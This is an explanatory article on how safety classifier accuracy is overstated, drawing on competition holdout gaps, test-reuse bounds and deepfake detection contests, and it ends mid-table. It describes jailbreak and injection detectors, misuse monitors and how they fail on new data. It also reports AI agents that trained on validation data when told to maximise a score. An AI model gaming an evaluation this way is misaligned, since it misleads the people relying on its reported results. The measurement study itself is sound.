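# How much published safety classifier accuracy is overstated: estimates from competition holdout gaps

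## What a reported accuracy figure claims, and how a hidden test set checks it

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, images, video or conversations as harmful or harmless. AI companies use these models to screen chatbot inputs and outputs, and social platforms use them to moderate posts. The performance figures that developers publish depend a good deal on where the test data came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a detector of malicious prompts on 18 datasets and measured its AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test items come from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin kept each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912, which means the detector ranked the harmless prompt higher in about 88 of every 1,000 pairs, up from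 4.

Both figures are correct, the 0.996 for prompts from familiar sources and the 0.912 for prompts from unfamiliar ones. A company deciding whether to deploy the detector mostly needs to know how it performs on prompts from unfamiliar sources. If the difference were always about the same size, a reader could subtract it from any published figure. Whether it is that consistent depends on what causes it.

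Safety classifiers fall into three rough groups. Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors screen the input to a language model. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will process, such as an email. Harmful-content classifiers look for toxic comments, hate speech or deepfakes (realistic synthetic footage), usually for a platform. Misuse monitors check conversations with a deployed AI model for dangerous projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor. Fast classifiers check whether a message touches on biological, chemical or cyber risks, and anything they flag goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the response using a threat taxonomy and blocks it if the risk is high. A guard model is any classifier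 that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, so the term covers most detectors and monitors.

### The measures

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, here (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that flagged nothing would score 90%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%).

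All four depend on a threshold. Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches the threshold. The operating point is the chosen threshold together with the resulting recall and false positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

Two other common measures, AUC and log loss, need no threshold. AUC is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless item in which the harmful item has the higher score. The table's 100 harmful and 900 harmless items form 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the harmful item had the higher score in 85,500 of them. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. Log loss applies when the score is a probability. It is the average, over all items, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so lower is better. An item's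 loss is 0.11 if the correct label got a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it got 0.5, and 4.6 if it got 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average a lot. On the same 1,000 items, a classifier that called every item 10% likely to be harmful would have a log loss of about 0.33, even though it did not distinguish between items.

AUC has a serious weakness in safety work because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use because they flag too much harmless traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama-3, a detector named MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that attach an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught 0.2% of these attacks.

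An AUC of 0.92 is compatible with catching no attacks at a 5% false positive rate. This happens if about 8% of harmless prompts score above all the attacks and the other 92% score below them, because the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is then higher than every attack's score. On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of this family of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%.

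A reported false positive rate can also mislead. To set a threshold, a developer takes a sample of harmless items and picks the score that only 5% of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold this way on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, then ran MTK on harmless prompts from real users. It flagged 12% to 27% of them, depending on the language model. On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold gave a mean recall of 96.5% over the twelve attack families and a false positive rate of 23.6% on user prompts. Resetting the threshold on real prompts lowered the false positive rate to 5.4% and recall to 57%. So "96.5% recall at 5% false positives" would have been a fair report of the test with curated prompts, but no operator could have achieved both figures on that user traffic.

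### Public and private test sets

If a developer scores a hundred versions of a classifier on one test set and publishes the best result, they have chosen that version partly because it happened to fit that set. The published score is still a claim about accuracy on new data, but the test set is no longer independent evidence for it.

Competitions check the claim by hiding contestants' scores on part of the test data until the deadline. The organisers release a labelled training set and divide the test set into a public and a private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes how this works on Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform. Kaggle shuffles the two parts together and releases all the items without labels, so contestants should not know which part an item belongs to. Contestants submit predictions for every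 item, and the server scores both parts but shows only the public score, on a leaderboard. They then revise their models and resubmit, sometimes hundreds of times. After the deadline, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which determine the winner.

With a random split, the public and private parts of the test set are samples from the same pool, so a model that nobody had adapted to either would be expected to score the same on both. Only the public labels influence contestants' choices, through the leaderboard. A private score therefore differs only by chance from the score the model would get on unlimited fresh data of the same kind, which the public score was meant to estimate. The holdout gap is the public score minus the private score, and under a random split it estimates how much contestants gained by tuning to the public items. Roelofs and colleagues note that contestants do have the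 private items, without labels, and could adapt to them in ways that need no labels, but they assume that this was rare.

Some competitions split their test data by time instead of at random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes the M5 contest, where contestants forecast daily Walmart sales and the private test covered a different period from the public one. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by factors such as 1.02 to 1.05, assuming that sales would rise in June as in earlier years. Sales did not follow that pattern in June 2016, and those teams ranked poorly on the private leaderboard. In a case like this, the holdout gap reflects both tuning to the public score and a real change in the data, and the two scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

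Bönisch and Losaria also put the average difference between public and private scores on Kaggle at 5–10% of the range of public scores. Their formula uses absolute differences, so a model that did better on the private test counts toward the average the same way as one that did worse. The figure therefore measures how much scores change between the two tests, not how much public scores overstate performance.

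Some organisers use "private" more loosely. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?* on DrivenData, another competition platform, the public leaderboard generally uses a third to a half of the test items and the final score uses all of them. For a measure that averages over items, such as accuracy, the gap between the public and final scores is therefore only a half to two thirds of the gap between scores on the public items and scores on the hidden ones.

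### Optimism as a sum of gaps

Optimism is the amount by which a reported figure exceeds performance in the setting the reader cares about. For recall at a fixed operating point, it splits into parts:

reported recall − deployed recall = reuse and contamination gap + source gap + attack gap

Four measurements of the same classifier define the parts. Call its recall on the developer's own test set R(test), on fresh items from the same sources R(fresh), on items from sources absent from training R(new), and on items from new sources when people are searching for inputs that it misses R(attack). Then the right-hand side is

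[R(test) − R(fresh)] + [R(fresh) − R(new)] + [R(new) − R(attack)]

The middle terms cancel, so the sum holds by definition. It is useful for showing which measurements are missing. A study that reports only R(test) and R(attack) gives the total but not its causes.

The bracket that begins with R(test) covers the reuse gap and contamination. The reuse gap comes from choosing or tuning models by their score on the same test set used to report accuracy. Contamination means that the training data included test items or close copies of them.

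| Gap | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Reuse | Hidden items drawn at random from the same pool, as on a private leaderboard |
| Contamination | Items written after the developer collected the training data |
| Source | A dataset kept wholly out of training, as in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing |
| Attack | A red-team contest in which people see what the classifier catches and try again |

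Reuse and contamination need different tests because a private leaderboard can fail to detect contamination. If a language model was trained on the whole dataset, including the labels, it had equal exposure to the public and private items, so the holdout gap is zero.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wrote a similar sum for image classifiers, with separate gaps for adapting to the test set, a change in the data, and random sampling error. The recall sum above leaves out sampling error, which is safe only with large tests. With 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues could measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. A recall of 80% measured on 100 harmful items is uncertain by about eight points either way, enough to hide a modest gap.

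Three other conditions apply. "Fixed operating point" has to mean a fixed false positive rate on the harmless traffic in each setting, with the threshold reset where necessary. Otherwise a classifier can keep its recall on new data by flagging far more of everything, as MTK did with the Dolly threshold. The terms also have to be in the same unit, so Fomin's fall of 0.084 in AUC can't be added to a fall in recall from a red-team contest. Finally, the attack gap applies in full only where everyone who sends harmful items is trying to get past the classifier, which is roughly true of jailbreaks but much less true of toxic comments, since many of those come from people who gave the filter no thought.

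Precision does not fit into the sum because it also depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The classifier in the table had a precision of 64% when one item in ten was harmful. If only one item in a hundred is harmful, and recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, precision drops to about 14%. The classifier has not got worse, and even an accurate measurement of its recall would not have predicted the drop.

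### A harder test or an overstated score

A lower score on hidden data indicates that the original figure was overstated only if the hidden data resemble the setting of interest. If the hidden data are simply harder, the score falls even when the original figure was accurate.

Image classification has the best-studied example. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. The researchers also made three test sets from a single pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, but the sets differed in how often crowdworkers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. On the photographs that workers picked most often, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. On photographs that matched the original set's pick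 rate, they scored 11.8 points lower. The same models' average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points because of a selection choice that most readers of a benchmark would not notice.

Even the matched set was harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the measured pick rates, which came from only about ten workers per photograph. A high measured rate probably overstates the true rate a bit for a photograph from an unfiltered pool, but is probably accurate for one from the original set, which had already been filtered. Matching on measured rates therefore pairs easy photographs from the original set with harder ones from the pool. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph, the average pick rate was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the replica. After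 they corrected for the bias, 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

Safety tests are more exposed to this problem because their makers often select hard cases on purpose. OpenAI built the test for its misuse monitor partly from borderline cases in production traffic. A jailbreak test in the same document shows how much selection can change a score. Attacker models wrote the prompts under instructions to get past GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to give unsafe help on 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the newer GPT-6 Astra refused on 97.3%. OpenAI states that the older model's result does not represent its performance on real traffic. The test measured refusals by the language model itself, but a classifier would also score poorly on prompts selected to beat it.

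Sometimes the hidden data pose a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 unseen items from JBB-Behaviors. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation. The overlap makes the perfect score suspect, but the unseen items appear to be plain harmful and harmless requests, with no injected instructions. Fomin also measured 0% recall on harmful requests for a ProtectAI injection detector. The drop is probably due in large part to testing the detector on a task it wasn't built for, so it would be a mistake to count the full 1.000 as overstatement.

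One way to tell difficulty from overstatement is to check how well a classifier does on the new data after training on similar data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world changes in data, measures each drop against an in-distribution comparison of this kind, usually by changing how items are split between training and test. It calls the measurement "crucial but subtle" and chooses the comparison case by case. For a guard model, this would mean training a second copy on part of the new source and testing both copies on the rest. If both do badly, the items are hard, but if only the original does badly, the shortfall is a source gap. The comparison is informative about deployment only if the new source looks like the traffic the classifier will meet. Fomin makes the same reservation about LODO, whose estimate can be too pessimistic or too optimistic when the datasets are unrepresentative.

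## Repeated scoring on one test set

The reuse gap can appear even when all the data come from one source and every label is correct. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a detector, each of which would label exactly 80% of new items correctly. On a test set of 10,000 items, their scores differ by chance, typically deviating from 80% by the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the highest of the 1,000 scores is about 1.3 points too high. The developer keeps that version and reports 81.3%, but it gets 80% on new data. In practice, some versions really are better than others, so part of the top version's lead is real.

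A developer who also uses earlier scores to build new versions can inflate the test score much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no classifier. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps each submission that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept labels for each item. With 10,000 test items, a kept submission gets about 50.4% of them right on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the vote scores about 57% on the test set and 50% on any other data.

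### Two error bounds

If a developer fixes k models before seeing any score on a test set of n items, the probability that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), by Hoeffding's inequality summed over the models. For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, all the scores are within 2.3 points of the models' true accuracies with 95% probability. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million, so adding models widens it only slightly.

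The formula fails once the choice of the next model depends on earlier scores, because the model is then no longer independent of the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) compares this case with the one where models are chosen independently of the test set.

| How the developer chooses k models | Order of the error | n = 10,000, k = 1,000, constants aside |
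|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 2.6 points |
| Each may depend on earlier scores, worst case | √(k / n) | 32 points |

The overstatement from the voting attack grows at the worst-case rate, though with a smaller constant. It reached 7 points, and four times as many submissions would double it. A developer who tunes against one test set for a thousand rounds could fall somewhere between these cases, but theory alone is not enough to determine where.

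### Evidence from Kaggle

Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting to the test set in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used accuracy, 40 used AUC, and the rest used log loss or a ranking measure. They examined the accuracy contests at three levels.

First they plotted every submission's private score against its public score. In all but one contest, the trend stayed close to the line where the two are equal. If contestants had mainly been tuning to the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. Then they repeated the plot for the top 10% of submissions, where tuning should show most. Some contests deviated from the line, typically by a point or less, and not always in the expected direction. In a contest about insurance purchases with 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were about a point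 higher than their private scores, but in a speech recognition contest of similar size, the leaders did better on the private items.

The third level was a null model, which calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. It takes a submission with a known number of mistakes and randomly splits the test items into a public and a private part. In most of the largest contests, more submissions had improbably large gaps than chance would produce. These gaps were most common in the top 10% of submissions and least common in each team's first submission, which is the pattern expected from tuning. So some overfitting probably happened. But on a test of 200,000 items even a trivial gap is statistically significant, and the model does not account for the similarity between many submissions.

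Averaged over all submissions, the difference between public and private accuracy was within two points in most contests and centred on zero. Five contests fell outside that range. Two of them had non-random splits, and one of those two used brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the smaller part of the test set had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting. Two university spam-filtering contests, perhaps the closest of the contests to safety classification, had 1,757 public items each and stayed within two points.

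The evidence on AUC is thinner, because Kaggle's archive has only total scores for contests that used it and Roelofs and colleagues could not compute error bars. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, used AUC in its first toxicity contest, in 2018. More than 4,500 teams tried to detect six kinds of toxicity in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. *Toxic Comment Classification Challenge*, by Mulyukov, Sheng and colleagues, reports that the winner scored 0.9890 on the public leaderboard and 0.9885 on the private one, a difference of five pairs in 10,000.

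Another contestant listed both scores for eight models in a blog post, *Kaggle: Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge* (2018). Seven scored better on the public comments, and the average gap was 0.0005, the same as the winner's. The team's final combined model had a gap of 0.0003, while a simple tree-based model had the largest, at 0.0013. Heavy tuning would tend to produce the opposite order, so the public comments may just have been slightly easier for most models.

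The winning Jigsaw team used its own model to label the test comments, including the private ones, and then trained on them. This technique, called pseudo-labelling, raised its leaderboard score from 0.9880 to 0.9885. Roelofs and colleagues assumed this kind of adaptation was rare, and comparing public with private scores cannot detect it. Jigsaw had also collected a new test set after a leak, so neither score shows how far its comments differed from the training data.

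"Shake-up", the change in ranks when the private scores come out, is a misleading measure of overfitting, though Kaggle users often rely on it. In the Jigsaw competition, Mulyukov's team had a private score of 0.9858, only 0.0027 below the winner, and finished 1,074th. With a thousand teams in such a narrow range, a chance difference of 0.0005 can move a team by hundreds of places. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks for this reason.

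### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Kaggle contestants see only a public score and know that a private one will follow. Many researchers have no such check, and some choose their settings using the same data on which they report results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, using five benchmarks and eight model designs for each. In every run, they drew fresh training, validation and test sets from one pool, picked 30 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and training length, and trained a model with each. They then chose one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. They did 30 runs per design, training 36,000 models in total.

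The test score of the model with the best validation score is a fair estimate of that model's accuracy, because nobody used the test set to choose it. The inflation is the difference between that score and the highest test score among all the models.

| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Mean inflation per design, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
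| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| MNIST-1D (artificial digit signals) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 |

The inflation was positive for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. In 35 of them it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, which is somewhat reassuring for researchers comparing methods. But because the bias was always upward, averaging results does not cancel it out as it does noise.

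When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight designs on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. The top design did not change. But when they tuned only one design on the test set and left its rivals tuned on validation data, that design overtook a competitor in 18 of 40 cases. A company that tunes its own guard model on a benchmark and runs other companies' models without tuning them makes a similarly uneven comparison, so its lead may be partly an artefact of the tuning.

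The study probably understates the gap a determined developer could produce. Its random settings did not depend on earlier scores, so the milder of the two bounds applies, and it made only 30 tries. Fregonara and colleagues say that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a reanalysis of many such searches, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). By that account, the reanalysis found that overfitting from tuning is common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings do worse on new data than the defaults.

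### Why the effect is usually small

One reason is that models tend to get the same items right and wrong. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and counted how often two of them were both right or both wrong on the same photograph. This happened 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models get lucky on the same items, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues estimate that this similarity allows about four times as many models to be tested safely on ImageNet, provided the models are fixed in advance.

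Developers also use less of the feedback than they could. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who checks only whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best learns very little about the individual test items. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI agents in place of human researchers. The agents trained models on eight tasks and tried to improve their scores on a validation set they could not see. In one condition they got the full score after each attempt, and in another they learned only whether the score had improved. The agents with less feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on held-out data. On the five classification tasks, with at most 50 attempts, these agents' validation and held-out scores differed by no more than 1.9 points.

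In a further test, a second agent received only the training data and a 32-token summary of the first agent's method. It matched the first agent's performance to within 5% at 38 of 41 stages. A method that fits in 32 tokens cannot contain much information about thousands of validation items.

The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation items and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because an agent had trained on the validation data. For safety classifiers, this seems to merit more attention than the reassuring half of the study. A developer who tests on a public benchmark usually has the items and their labels and, unlike Kaggle's contestants, can read every miss and write training examples to fix it.

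Mania and colleagues also mention other researchers' finding that test reuse does less harm when a classifier must choose among many labels, as on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. A safety classifier that chooses between harmful and harmless has only two labels, so it gets the least protection from this effect.

### Leaderboards that leak less

Blum and Hardt's Ladder makes a rule of looking only for clear improvements. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the published score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is one point and the best score is 80%, the Ladder reports 80% again for a model that scores 80.6%, so the developer cannot tell whether the model was slightly better or much worse. Since the best score can rise by a full point at most about 100 times, the leaderboard reveals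 little about the test set, however many models people submit.

With a suitable margin, the error of the best published score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 12 points for 10,000 items (n) and 1,000 submissions (k), compared with 32 for a leaderboard that reveals everything. The bound's advantage is that it grows slowly, reaching only 13 points at a million submissions. It holds even against deliberate attacks, so the error in ordinary use should be far smaller. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest through a version that sets the margin automatically, and the top ten barely changed.

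*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, an algorithm that compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout data. The developer can use the training data freely but can access the holdout data only through the algorithm. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the developer gets the holdout score with random noise added. With n holdout examples, the algorithm can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided that the developer overfits at most on the order of n² times.

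Neither method makes up for a small test set. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, made the Ladder overfit on simulated data from 120 cases, split about equally into training, leaderboard and final sets. None of the 1,000 input variables had any real connection to the outcome. The attacker submitted a model for each variable, kept the last one that changed the leaderboard score, then tried adding each remaining variable to it, and so on for ten rounds. The leaderboard error fell to about 0.4, on a scale where predicting the average gives 1, but the expected error on the final set was still close to 1. The Ladder also overfitted under this attack on real data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study.

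This does not contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem, because with about 40 leaderboard cases and nearly 10,000 submissions, their bound would allow an error of about 0.7 even for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed publishing an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead of the exact score, which makes the useful variables harder to identify. This method performed better in their experiments.

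### Tests with a few hundred items

Most of the reassuring results come from tests with thousands of items, and safety tests are often much smaller. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on making language models' outputs safer, used 100 prompts from the HarmBench collection for one evaluation and 600 for another. It ran each prompt three times, which reduces the noise from the model's random outputs but not the error from using a small number of prompts.

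For a classifier with a true recall of 80%, the standard error of recall measured on 300 harmful items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 points. The table shows how far the measured recall of the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions would exceed its true recall on average. The last column assumes that any two versions are both right or both wrong on 85% of the items, as the ImageNet models were.

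| Harmful items | Standard error | Best of 20, independent mistakes | Best of 20, similar versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| 600 | 1.6 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |

The finding that reusing a test set inflates scores by less than a point does not apply to a test of 300 items. If a developer has tried 20 versions of a classifier on a test that small, the inflation is more likely a few points, or less if the versions are nearly identical. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks.

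*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) is a contestant's analysis of a contest that scored entries on 103 images, to five decimal places. Design choices that helped a lot on the public part of the test set also helped on the private part, but those that helped only slightly did not. The threshold was about 0.01 on the contest's score, though that figure applies only to this one entry.

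Formal guarantees are little help for a test set of 300 items. Bertran and colleagues calculated how far a score could be off after 50 one-bit answers and up to seven improvements. With 5,000 items, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 300 items, the same formula gives margins of 10 and 19 points.

Stable rankings may not carry over either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 715,312 automated safety evaluations of 26 small language models. The rankings shifted substantially depending on how answers that the automatic judge found ambiguous were treated. These were tests of language models, not classifiers, but a guard model's test set can also contain ambiguous items, and a larger sample does not remove that problem.

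Safety tests also tend to report several numbers, such as recall for each kind of harm and a false positive rate. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that this can weaken the protection of revealing only the best score, because many more models can count as an improvement. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combining the promising ones. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the 90th-percentile gap between published and held-out results averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks. The average was 8.4 points when the leaderboard revealed per-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. With per-task results, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on the held-out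 data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% with the single score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development, and few developers would submit thousands of random combinations without meaning to game the test.

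## Safety competitions whose hidden data differed from the public data

The holdout gap was close to zero in contests that split their data randomly, such as Jigsaw's 2018 toxicity competition. In several later safety contests, the organisers instead put new people, new forging tools or footage from another source into the hidden test, because a detector in real use will meet all of these. The resulting gaps are often much larger, and they combine the effects of tuning and of the new data. Separating the two effects requires scores for the same model on both the old and new kinds of data, which the headline figures of the best-known contest don't include.

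### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Meta, then called Facebook, ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. Contestants had to estimate the probability that a ten-second clip contained a swapped face. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set of 119,154 clips of 486 people, all made from footage of paid actors. About 84% of the clips were fake. The public test set had 4,000 clips, half of them fake, showing 214 other people. Some of the fakes were made with a face-swapping method that wasn't used in the training set.

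The private test had 10,000 clips, again half fake. Half of all the clips were made for the challenge from footage of 260 new actors. The other half was organic video, meaning real and fake clips that Meta found on the internet. In each test, the organisers altered about 79% of the clips with effects such as blur, noise and overlaid images. The private test also had a few alterations that the public test lacked, such as a filter that adds a dog's nose and ears.

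The Deepfake Detection Challenge drew 2,114 teams, which submitted more than 35,000 models. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives the best accuracy as 82.56% on the public test and 65.18% on the private one, but the two figures belong to different entrants. Selim Seferbekov's model scored 65.18% and won the contest after ranking fourth on the public leaderboard. The next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th there. Meta gives neither Seferbekov's public score nor the public leader's private one, so the two percentages don't show how much accuracy any single model lost.

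The reported accuracies may also be log losses in another form. Kaggle ranked the entries by log loss, and Seferbekov's was 0.42798. Raising e to the power of −0.42798 gives 0.6518, which matches the reported accuracy of 65.18% to four digits. That figure looks like the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct labels, and is probably not the share of clips that it labelled correctly.

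The share of correct labels was probably higher. In *DFGC 2021*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2021) later measured an AUC of 0.984 for the winning model on challenge-made clips. An AUC that high usually goes with an accuracy above 90% at a sensible threshold. If it did here, the model's total accuracy would have been above 70% even if it had guessed at random on the organic half. Meta's remark that no contestant reached 70% on the private test would then also refer to the converted log loss.

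If Meta converted the public figure in the same way, 82.56% corresponds to a log loss of 0.192, the best score anyone achieved on the public test. Dolhansky and colleagues report the log loss of the top five models separately for the two halves of the private test. Seferbekov's model scored 0.198 on the half made up of new clips created for the challenge, so moving from the public test to those clips raised its log loss by at most 0.007. Three of the other four winners scored between 0.170 and 0.188 on the new clips, better than the best public score. The private clips may have been slightly easier, because they left out the unfamiliar face-swapping method. Still, these scores show no sign that the eventual winners had overfitted to the public test.

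On organic video, Seferbekov's log loss was 0.661, only a little better than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time. The other four winners were between 0.66 and 0.70, and NTechLab's model, the best of the five on challenge-made clips, did worse than constant guessing. Almost the whole fall therefore came from the change of source. (The field as a whole did worse still, with about 40% of submissions scoring worse than constant guessing on the full private test.)

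A log loss near 0.69 makes the failure look more complete than it was. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the winning model had an AUC of 0.717 on organic video, so some of what it had learned carried over, but overconfident mistakes raised its log loss. An operator with a labelled sample of internet video could have rescaled the probabilities to improve the log loss without changing the AUC. The fall in AUC from 0.984 to 0.717 is the better measure of how much performance the model lost.

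Some of that fall may have occurred because the hidden videos were harder to classify, since Meta deliberately added makeup tutorials, paintings and other material likely to confuse a detector. All five winners fine-tuned their networks only on the challenge's training data, so the contest provides no comparison with a detector trained on similar internet video.

The winners' final order deserves little weight. Less than 0.01 in log loss separated first place from fifth, and *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that removing a few fake clips or adding slightly more blur could have changed the ranking. Seferbekov ranked fourth of the five on challenge-made clips and won because his model did least badly on organic ones.

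### Different new sources, different falls

Peng and colleagues ran the same top two models from Meta's challenge on several other kinds of deepfake. They used face swaps submitted in 2021 to the DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC), in which some people make face swaps and others try to detect them, and Celeb-DF, an older collection of celebrity face swaps.

| Test data | AUC, Meta's 1st place | AUC, Meta's 2nd place |
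|---|---|---|
| Challenge-made clips | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.904 | 0.950 |
| Organic video | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| Face swaps submitted to DFGC 2021 | 0.682 | 0.696 |

The last three sources were all new to these models, and the drops range from 0.035 to 0.30. Testing the second-place model only on Celeb-DF would have suggested that it performed well on unfamiliar data. The DFGC figures also include some attack gap, because many contestants had added adversarial noise, which is small pixel changes meant to cause detector errors.

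Detectors from the 2021 contest were also tested in reverse, on Meta's data. They could train only on Celeb-DF data or on new fakes made from it, and the contest alternated week-long rounds of making fakes and detecting them. In the last round, the best of 28 detectors had a mean AUC of 0.94 on the other side's latest fakes, and the median detector had 0.60. When Peng and colleagues ran these detectors on Meta's test data, the highest AUC was 0.682, so the contest leader's AUC fell by at least 0.26. On FaceForensics++, another standard collection, the highest was 0.732.

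A detector's AUC in the contest was almost no guide to its AUC on other deepfakes. Across the entries, the correlation between the two was 0.07 for Meta's data and 0.19 for FaceForensics++. Peng and colleagues attribute the good contest scores largely to inside knowledge. Over several rounds, the leading teams had worked out what the other side was doing, then generated similar fakes and adversarial examples to train on. This is a sensible way to defend against a known opponent, but the resulting score measures performance against that opponent only.

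### New faces, then new footage

The 2022 DFGC comes closest to a controlled experiment, because its organisers changed the test data in two steps and published every finalist's score at each step. *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes three test sets. The public set had 2,228 clips of 20 people, with fakes made by seven methods. The first private set had 2,166 clips of 20 different people, with fakes made by the same methods. The second private set had 895 clips, mostly film and television scenes, from face-swapping apps and YouTube. Contestants could not train on any of the contest's videos. Of the 25 teams on the public leaderboard, eight submitted their code for the final test.

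| Team | Public set | New faces, same methods | Apps and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanChen | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| OPDAI | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.851 |
| guanjz | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.746 |
| jiachenlei | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| wany | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.841 |
| leobryan | 0.957 | 0.864 | 0.813 |
| xwj | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.721 |
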